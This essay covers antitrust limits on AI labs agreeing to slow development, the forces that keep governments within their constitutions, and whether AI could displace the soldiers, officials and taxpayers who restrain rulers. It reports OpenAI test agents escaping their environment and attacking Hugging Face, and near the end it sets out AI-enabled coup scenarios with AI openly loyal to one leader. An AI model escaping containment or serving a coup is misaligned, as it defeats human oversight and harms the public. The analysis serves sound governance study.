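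Section 1 would ban many ordinary contracts if read literally, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If two restaurants bought a delivery van together, a court would ask whether this made delivery cheaper or helped them raise prices. If they agreed to serve fewer meals so that both could charge more, the agreement would be automatically illegal, or illegal per se, and the court would not consider their reasons. Agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output usually fall into this category.

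An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks like a limit on output, and earlier agreements to hold back a technology give courts reason for suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the country's four main carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing anti-pollution equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. These agreements made things easier for the carmakers but left the public with dirtier air, whereas AI developers would claim that slower innovation protects the public.

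The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court held, without asking whether this was true, that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people if they are badly made, and the Court did not think judges should protect the public by giving manufacturers monopoly privileges. Anyone who thought an industry too dangerous for competition could ask Congress for an exemption.

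Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything. The engineers' ban also applied to both simple and dangerous jobs, whereas AI developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a safety test. But the Court objected mainly to the safety argument itself, and a narrower agreement would still rest on it. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government had promised not to.

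### How developers could arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides on its own to hold back, because Section 1 requires an agreement. But appeals for voluntary restraint have a poor record. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused.

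A contract to pause together would carry the most legal risk. Each company could instead sign its own contract with a shared auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Any version would work only if the companies committed to it, reported failures to one another, checked compliance and punished cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

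A statute would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby for the statute together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt trucking companies. So AI companies may jointly ask Congress to slow all of them down, even where an agreement among themselves to slow down would be legally risky.

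### Testing, information and standards

Existing law allows a good deal of cooperation on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also suggests that companies could report accidents to one another and share computing power for safety tests.

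The Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends the statement as a model for sharing information about weaknesses in AI systems, but warns that talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development come much closer to what Section 1 prohibits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also helps joint research ventures, which courts must judge under the rule of reason and which face only single damages if they notify the government. But Congress wrote the Act for companies that want to do research together, so it offers little to those that want to agree to limit their research. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* advises companies to invest jointly in safety research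 while each sets its own development timetable.

Hovenkamp prefers private standards to agreements among competitors on how much to innovate. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), from his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, he argues that competitors cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation, because they will choose the most profitable amount, which is almost certainly much lower. Some 600 private bodies already set standards in the United States, and courts usually accept reasonable standards. In *Eliason*, a federal appeals court upheld a private body's construction standards for commercial refrigerators, which manufacturers could consult before selling a product. Members of such a body may agree not to use a product it has found unsafe, and insurers may refuse to cover that product.

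Companies can also misuse standards. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring organised votes in a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipes out of its code, regardless of their merits. A frontier developer could likewise argue for a test that its own model passes easily. Standards work best when experts broadly know what a safe product looks like, as they do with refrigerators. Experts would first have to agree on how to test an AI system that designs its successor.

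Joint safety work can itself create a lead. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points to Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic set up to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members received exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any on public sale.

Companies have had little official guidance on where the limits are. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The agencies began a public inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and took comments until May, but had issued no new guidelines by July. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to sue over a particular plan. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs.

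### Pacing, or a cartel?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the question into politics on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, limits on pace agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments.

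For the second step, Amodei suggested checkpoints. A model that reached a certain capability, such as breaking into computers unaided, would have to meet specified safety conditions before its developer could go further. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed versions of the idea within hours.

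The best argument for an agreement is that a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages and gets little of the safety. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but each may keep going because it expects the others to keep going. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Many employees also want more caution. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

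Critics reply that a cartel would ask for the same thing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the leading companies spend heavily on training because they fear being overtaken, and that an agreement would remove that fear and let them spend less. It compares the proposed evaluators to the published rates that American railway cartels once sought. Publishing rates exposed railways that were secretly giving discounts, which helped the others keep prices high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

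The request for inspectors fits both explanations, since an honest safety agreement and a cartel each need to catch cheats. The agreement's terms would be better evidence of its purpose. A safety agreement could leave companies free to cut the price of existing models and sell them without limit, and could let newcomers catch up to the agreed limit on capability. If the agreement also covered prices, or if the companies themselves decided who could join, the cartel explanation would be more convincing.

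Other critics think companies don't need an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, said existing law already deals with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Hovenkamp objects that such enforcement comes after the harm, and that if it worked well enough, builders and manufacturers would hardly need so many safety standards. His objection is especially strong for irreversible accidents. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and want safety talks to go ahead without one.

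These objections are persuasive about testing and shared warnings, which mostly need no exemption, but they do not help a company that wants its rivals to make a binding promise to slow down.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was open to updating the 2014 statement for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered the companies a meeting and said in mid-September that none had asked for one. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by 7 October they had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September,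 but Congress had passed no law on pacing by early December.

Most competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law and rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help develop its successor; Anthropic already waits 14 days. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot.

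A compulsory wait between one AI system and the next would rule out growth towards a limit date, because such growth needs ever shorter gaps between systems. Each generation could still make a bigger jump than the last. If the wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, it would also give followers two or three months to catch up with the leader each time.

### Cheats, outsiders and mergers

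A secret breach could create the lead that an agreement was supposed to prevent. Suppose two equally capable developers agree to slow down, but one secretly continues to double its capability every four months. The table shows the ratio of the cheating developer's capability to its rival's when the breach is discovered.

| Agreed pace | Found out after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
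|---|---|---|---|
| Double every 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Double every 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Stop completely | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |

If two companies agree to slow down and one secretly breaks the agreement, it can gain a lead, whereas without the agreement the two would have stayed level. The stricter the agreement, the more a company gains by breaking it, so breaches of a complete stop must be detected much sooner than breaches of a mild slowdown. A company that sold the better model it had built would reveal its breach, but it could instead keep the model for its own research. Its employees might still report the breach.

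Outside evaluators might also notice, if companies let them see enough. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

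If everyone complied, a shared limit on capability would preserve rivalry better than a shared slowdown. When two companies both halve their pace, the leader keeps the same proportional lead. If both must stop at the same level until they can prove that their safeguards work, the follower catches up while the leader waits. But if safeguards were the main difficulty and the leader was also better at them, it would meet the requirement first and pull ahead again.

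Developers outside the agreement could keep going. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the Americans halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would disappear in a year and a twelve-month lead in two. Catching up might take longer, since followers lose the benefit of copying once they get close. At first the outsiders would become comparable rivals, which would serve the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent a runaway lead. The danger would be that they overtook the Americans and the agreement had no provision for speeding up again.

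Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would therefore join a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed ready for that in September. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to protect American hegemony.

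Cooperation could also go so far that the companies stop being rivals. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a project which shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That would end a dangerous race, but it would also give the leader its competitor's help when competition mattered most. If several companies did the same, only one project might remain, with nobody able to replace it. Supporters of a single international project accept the loss of competition and rely on other constraints.

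Under the guidelines withdrawn in 2024, the agencies would not normally challenge a research collaboration over its effect on innovation if at least three other independent efforts had the resources and incentive to do similar research. A joint project of all the leading developers would fail that test. A shared limit on pace might also fail it, even if the companies kept separate laboratories, because no independent effort at the frontier would be free to go faster.

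Partial ownership already makes it harder to tell which companies are independent. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and develops its own AI models. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Alphabet's subsidiary Google DeepMind. Such an investor can profit from a rival's success and may have less reason to object if the two companies' research plans converge.

OpenAI wrote in its November essay that it wanted many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI would have to set aside the promise in its charter if another laboratory got close enough to win and OpenAI still wanted that laboratory to have a competitor.

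## What keeps a government within its constitution when no one matches its force?

Many governments obey their constitutions even though no one else in the country has the force to make them. Political theorists explain this partly by elections and partly by the government's need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

Thomas Hobbes doubted in 1651 that law could bind a sovereign, because a ruler can repeal any law that troubles him. The usual reply is that courts enforce the constitution. Levinson (2011) objects in *Parchment and Politics* that this leaves unexplained, in another scholar's words, why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

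American courts have no soldiers to enforce their rulings against a president, and presidents have both defied and obeyed them. In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, President Lincoln let the army hold suspected rebels without bringing them before a judge. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered a general to produce one of them, John Merryman. The general refused, and Taney wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome". In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and Truman gave them back the same day.

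In *Law for Leviathan*, Levinson (2024) treats both constitutional and international law as attempts to impose law on states, which normally make and enforce the law themselves. On this view, a constitution works only if powerful people have their own reasons to follow it.

### Branches and parties

Madison expected the ambitions of rival branches to check one another. Levinson points out that this works only if the people in each branch want to defend the constitution's limits and if the arrangements that give them power are harder to overturn than those limits, and that Madison never explained either condition.

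Levinson and Richard Pildes had already argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that politicians in the United States mostly lack the first of these motives. Members of Congress want their party to succeed more than they want Congress to be powerful. The branches compete much as Madison hoped when different parties hold Congress and the presidency, but the competition weakens or disappears when one party holds both. The article caused controversy months before it appeared because it challenged what American children learn at school, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

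Some evidence supports Levinson and Pildes. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress gives executive agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites the investigations of Watergate, the intelligence agencies in the 1970s and the Iran-Contra affair, all of which took place when opposing parties held Congress and the White House. But these are selected examples, and when the political scientist David Mayhew counted major investigations between 1946 and 1990, he found about as many under one-party control as under divided control. Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz used fuller data in 2008 and found that divided government did increase investigations.

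Party loyalty doesn't always protect a president from Congress or the courts. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to a Supreme Court that had struck down parts of his programme. His party held about three quarters of the Senate, which voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, where it died. Truman lost the steel seizure case in 1952, when Democrats controlled Congress and he or Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices.

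Divided government does not guarantee an effective check. Elinson's *The Merits of Faction* observes that divided government has become more common in the United States, while Congress has been unable to keep up with the growth of the president's power. A hostile Congress can investigate and refuse funding, but it may be too divided to pass a law over the president's veto.

Some countries reserve powers for the opposition. By convention, an opposition member chairs the British parliamentary committee that examines public spending, and German parties share committee chairs in proportion to their seats. These arrangements give the weaker party legal tools even when it cannot win a vote.

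### Why losers accept defeat

A party that loses an election can wait for the next one or try to seize power. In *How Democracy Works*, a chapter of *Crises of Democracy* (2019), the political scientist Adam Przeworski explains this choice by imagining that countries pick governments by tossing a coin. Even if neither side believes in democracy, the losers may accept the result because they could win the next toss, and the winners may agree to toss again because refusing would start a fight.

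The same reasoning applies to courts. Przeworski thinks the losing side obeys a judgment if it expects to win some later cases, and stops obeying once judges always favour the other side.

Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) turns Przeworski's argument into a formula. Suppose a party would win an election with probability p and a fight with probability q, and fighting would permanently destroy a share α of everything the government can distribute. If the winner takes everything, elections are worth p to the party and fighting is worth q × (1 − α), so the party accepts elections if p is at least q × (1 − α).

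A democracy can survive without any balance of force if fighting would destroy enough of what the victor stood to gain. A party allied with the army might have a 90% chance of winning a fight. If fighting destroyed a fifth of what there was to win, the party would accept elections only if it expected to win at least 72% of them. If fighting destroyed half, 45% would be enough. In this second case, even a party certain to win the fight would accept elections if it expected to win at least half of them.

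Limits on what election winners may take also help. In the coin-toss model in Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the loser keeps part of the pie. Suppose the army's party expects to win only 30% of elections, and fighting would destroy half the pie and leave the party with 45% of the original on average. If election winners take everything, the party averages only 30% by voting, so it fights. If winners must leave 40% to the losers, the party averages 46% by voting (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40), so it accepts elections.

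Rich democracies rarely collapse. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. This may be because people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy, as Przeworski (2005) argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium*. The pattern is better established than the reason for it, and *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, calls the explanations for it "mainly speculative".

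Przeworski thinks votes used to show roughly who would win a war, because when men are equally armed, an army's strength is proportional to its size. He concedes that votes no longer show this once war becomes professional and technical. They still show how many people would resist and over what, but that information is useful to a government only if the resistance could hurt it.

### Elections as an alarm

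Fearon thinks Przeworski leaves out the reason for having elections. If parties only want to take turns, they could toss a coin. Or one party could govern permanently and share the proceeds, knowing the others would fight if it stopped sharing. Fearon also asks why citizens who can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to rebel can't use the same threat to get good government directly.

His answer depends on what citizens can see. In his model, the ruler collects a fixed sum each year, and enough citizens protesting together can remove her. Suppose she collects 100 a year and values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's. If she steals everything, she gets 100 once and then loses office. If she keeps only 10 a year forever, that is also worth 100 to her. Citizens who can reliably remove a ruler who steals can therefore get as much as 90 a year.

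Each citizen may know only how the ruler has treated him. If a small protest goes unnoticed, the ruler can rob people separately, and nobody knows whether enough others have the same complaint. Fearon proves that under these conditions, the ruler keeps everything in any peaceful equilibrium of the model.

An election solves the problem of coordinating against a ruler because everyone knows when it is due. If the ruler cancels it or rigs it blatantly, everyone sees this at the same time and knows that others have seen it too. The count also combines what people knew only privately about the ruler's performance. In November 2004, Ukrainian officials declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner of the presidential run-off, although exit polls and observers suggested fraud. Hundreds of thousands of people filled the centre of Kyiv, the Supreme Court ordered a new vote, and Yanukovych lost it.

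A clear violation of election rules does not guarantee that anyone protests. Fearon's model has another equilibrium in which nobody does, because each person expects the others to stay at home. A ruler can also cheat just enough to leave people unsure whether she lost. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2014) show that competitive elections could emerge from dealings among the ruling elites alone, without a need to represent voters. In that case, the people whose resistance matters may be a few hundred officers and politicians.

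### When citizens disagree

Suppose a ruler gets 2 by obeying the constitution, 5 by a violation that succeeds, and 0 if resistance removes her. If resistance would remove her with probability q, a violation is worth 5 × (1 − q) on average, so she does better by obeying only if q is above 0.6.

The citizens might instead form two groups that can remove her only by acting together, each with a 70% probability of resisting. If the groups always make the same decision, q is 0.7 and she obeys. If they decide independently, q falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The violation is then worth 2.55, so she goes ahead, even though each group is as willing to resist as before.

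She can do better by attacking one group and bribing the other. If she pays 1 of her 5 to the second group, and this cuts its probability of resisting to 20%, q falls to 0.14. The violation is now worth 4 × 0.86, or 3.44.

Adding more groups can make the citizens weaker or stronger, depending on how many must resist to remove the ruler. Suppose there are ten groups, and each resists independently with a probability of 70%. If removing the ruler takes all ten, she falls less than 3% of the time. If any six are enough, she falls about 85% of the time. In the second case, no group has to match the ruler's force, and she cannot save herself by buying off one or two of them.

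Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. Citizens disagree about what they want from government, so they are unlikely to agree on their own about when it has gone too far. A constitution can help by giving them a common list of violations. Each group must then resist violations against the other, even when it would gain from them. It has a selfish reason to do so, because a group that stays quiet now can expect no help later.

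Weingast's main historical case is England in the 1680s. Charles II attacked the Whigs, one of the two main parties, by rewriting the charters of towns they controlled, and the other party, the Tories, let him. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well. In 1688 leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights the next year listed what a king could not do, including raising taxes without Parliament's consent.

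The case does not fit the theory neatly, because the English parties coordinated by inviting in a foreign army. William was also the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, and he landed with about 15,000 troops.

Contradictory provisions in a constitution make coordination harder. Przeworski gives the example of Chile before the 1973 coup, where one law authorised the military to search government buildings for weapons and another let the president keep soldiers out of public buildings. Some generals had been willing to stay out of politics as long as the president obeyed the constitution. Once each side could claim that the other was breaking the law, they could no longer use that rule to decide what to do.

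Voters may also recognise a violation but not care enough to change their vote. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between invented candidates, some of whom had undemocratic plans. They estimated in 2020 that only about 3.5% of voters would in practice abandon their preferred candidate over such plans.

### Soldiers and officials

David Hume thought it surprising that a few people could govern so many. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that "force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they expect to benefit from the government or believe it has a right to rule. Citizens as a whole no longer have more force than their rulers, but Hume added that even a despot who drove his subjects like animals had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler depends on the guards'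 opinion whatever weapons they carry.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, developed the idea into a theory of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler's money, information and ability to punish all come from people who do what they are told. If enough of them stop, the ruler loses power even if nobody attacks him.

In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. Most army commanders would not fight them, and the elected government fled. Kapp's opponents had no comparable force in the capital, but they defeated him by refusing to cooperate. Millions of workers went on strike, senior officials refused to carry out his orders, and the central bank would not give him money without an authorised signature. He gave up after four days.

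A ruler's dependence on other people does not restrain him if they choose to obey. In 1933 the German civil service largely served Hitler, whom the president had appointed under the constitution. Kapp's coup had been easy to recognise as a violation, whereas Hitler dismantled the constitution partly through decrees and laws that looked legal. Sharp's theory also has a gap when a ruler does not need the people he mistreats. A persecuted minority can strike without hurting a government that wants it gone, unless soldiers or officials from outside the minority also refuse to cooperate.

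Officials can refuse their own party's leader. On 2 January 2021 President Trump, who had lost the election, called Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, and said he wanted "to find 11,780 votes", one more than his margin of defeat there. Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused. He had no troops, but Trump needed someone in his position to change the count.

### Taxpayers and lenders

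A government short of money also has to consider the people who could supply it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied this to the English Crown in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying many of his creditors. Nobody could make a king pay, so lenders wanted high interest or didn't lend at all. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxation, and many of its members belonged to the class that lent to the government. A king who defaulted could expect trouble getting taxes or loans.

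North and Weingast show that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and that the interest rate fell from about 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. The Crown could borrow far more because it could no longer break its promises to lenders.

Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh questioned the timing in 2006, finding that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution and moved mainly with wars. The new institutions may have worked slowly, or lenders may have needed decades to trust them. The increase in borrowing is harder to dismiss as evidence that the institutions mattered.

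The lenders' power came partly from England having a foreign rival of comparable strength. England was at war with France from 1689 to 1697 and could not pay for the war out of ordinary revenue. A king at peace would have needed the lenders much less.

### What happens when people refuse

The largest test of Sharp's idea is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence, each with at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its aim within about a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the mainly violent ones. If success depended on matching the state's force, the armed campaigns should have done better.

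Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. More people can join a march or a strike than a guerrilla band, and a large crowd is more likely to include the relatives and neighbours of soldiers. In an earlier article they reported that defections by the security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, which would raise a one-in-three chance of success to about 96%.

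In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister and a senior general broke with President Marcos after a fraudulent election. Crowds blocked the tanks he sent against the rebels, and he fled within four days. In Burma in 1988 the protests were also enormous, but the army stayed loyal, killed thousands of people and remained in power.

The direction of cause is uncertain. Soldiers may desert because they can see that the ruler is finished, so their defection may be partly a result of the campaign's success. Organisers may also choose nonviolence where they expect the army to hold its fire, and historians are more likely to overlook small peaceful campaigns that failed early. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had.

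Chenoweth also observed that no campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain became an exception in 2011, when its monarchy survived protests that a larger share of its people had joined. Refusal by Bahrain's own citizens mattered less because the government had recruited many of its police from abroad and Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers to support it.

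### Does oil free a government from its citizens?

A government that sells oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone much. If dependence on taxpayers restrains governments, such a government should be less accountable.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments can tax lightly and buy support with public spending, they can pay for stronger security forces, and oil wealth may bring fewer of the social changes, such as more education, that usually accompany growth.

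Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of everything else that distinguishes Saudi Arabia from Denmark. Using data on 168 countries, in some cases back to 1800, they followed each country as its resource income changed and compared countries that had oil or minerals with neighbours that lacked them. They found no general tendency for resource income to make a country less democratic, and in some tests it seemed to help democracy.

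Haber and Menaldo's method deals better with permanent differences between countries, but it treats a barrel of oil in 1930 like one in 1990. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept most of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, largely in the 1970s. They reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, letting the effect change over time, and found that oil was associated with less movement towards democracy after about 1980. That fits the theory, because oil can free a government from relying on its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing date after years of argument over the same countries, which makes their result less persuasive than a prediction would have been.

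Oil also seems to protect dictatorships more than it endangers democracies. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark found in 2014 that reliance on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but found no similar harm to existing democracies. Norway already had working elections, courts and tax offices when it found oil in 1969, and it has kept them.

### Which checks need an equal?

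For one branch of government to check another, it needs comparable legal powers and usually the backing of a different party. Elections are a check only if a rival can win votes. Przeworski's bargain comes closest to requiring a balance of force, but only where violence would do little damage. A party sure to win a civil war could still prefer elections if the war would ruin what it was fighting for.

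Soldiers, officials, taxpayers and lenders can refuse to cooperate and so restrain a government far more powerful than any of them, but they need to agree roughly on what it may not do. Having many people who can refuse helps when any large share of them is enough to stop the government. It gives much less protection when all of them must refuse, or when the government can hire replacements.

Refusal to obey can bring down a government without putting a better one in its place. In the Archigos data on political leaders from 1875 to 2004, 75% of irregular leadership changes in autocracies, excluding foreign interventions, were coups in which members of the elite replaced one autocrat with another. A dictator's guards can remove him by refusing to obey, but citizens gain little if the guards choose his successor.

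## Do those constraints survive if AI replaces soldiers, officials and taxpayers?

Soldiers, officials and taxpayers can constrain a government by refusing to cooperate, but only while it needs them. AI could remove this constraint if it did their work well and reliably obeyed whoever was in charge. By late 2026 AI systems could out-argue professional persuaders and work alone at a computer for many hours, but every government still needed people to arrest suspects, collect taxes and guard its buildings.

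### Jobs that need people

Enforcing orders is probably the hardest job to take away from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, individually or as whole units, and may overthrow a government, or let somebody else do so, if it treats them or their families too badly. To remove both risks, AI would have to control machines that can search houses, hold back crowds and guard prisoners. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported attacking Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots, but soldiers operated them remotely.

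A ruler with an automated army would also come to depend on the security of its software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use such an army to crush any uprising, but that other people might take it over by hacking it or hiding instructions in its software.

AI could take over surveillance sooner than work that requires robots. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and AI could do much of that work with far fewer people. But surveillance alone did not stop about 70,000 people from marching through Leipzig on 9 October. The state knew about the march and had thousands of armed men ready, but they held back.

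To run an administration, AI would have to carry out a ruler's orders in thousands of offices and handle unforeseen cases sensibly. Officials do this work now, and some refuse orders, as Georgia's secretary of state did when President Trump asked him to find votes. AI could also strengthen a ruler before it replaced anyone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could examine every opponent's tax returns and leave supporters alone.

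In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete alone half the time. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this was at least 16 hours of a skilled person's work. But a 50% success rate would be far too low for a tax office, and most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check.

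AI would also have to produce the state's revenue, by doing much of the work in the economy while the government taxed its owners. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on company profits across all industries brought in about 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. AI companies pay only part of that 11.5%, so rich countries are far from relying on AI for revenue. If they did, they would depend on a handful of companies instead of millions of workers, unless the state owned the companies.

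Lastly, rulers need people to plan for them and to win over everyone else. AI has come furthest here. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Keeping a population loyal for years while opponents use AI to argue back is a much harder task. The persuasion a coup needs may be closer to what the study measured, since plotters often win by convincing everyone for a few hours that they have already won.

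### AI-enabled coups

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any took place in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI could change this. They assume AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning, and robots that can replace soldiers, neither of which existed in 2026.

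One of the three dangers they describe is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The manufacturer might then train them to follow both the law and the president, without making clear which comes first.

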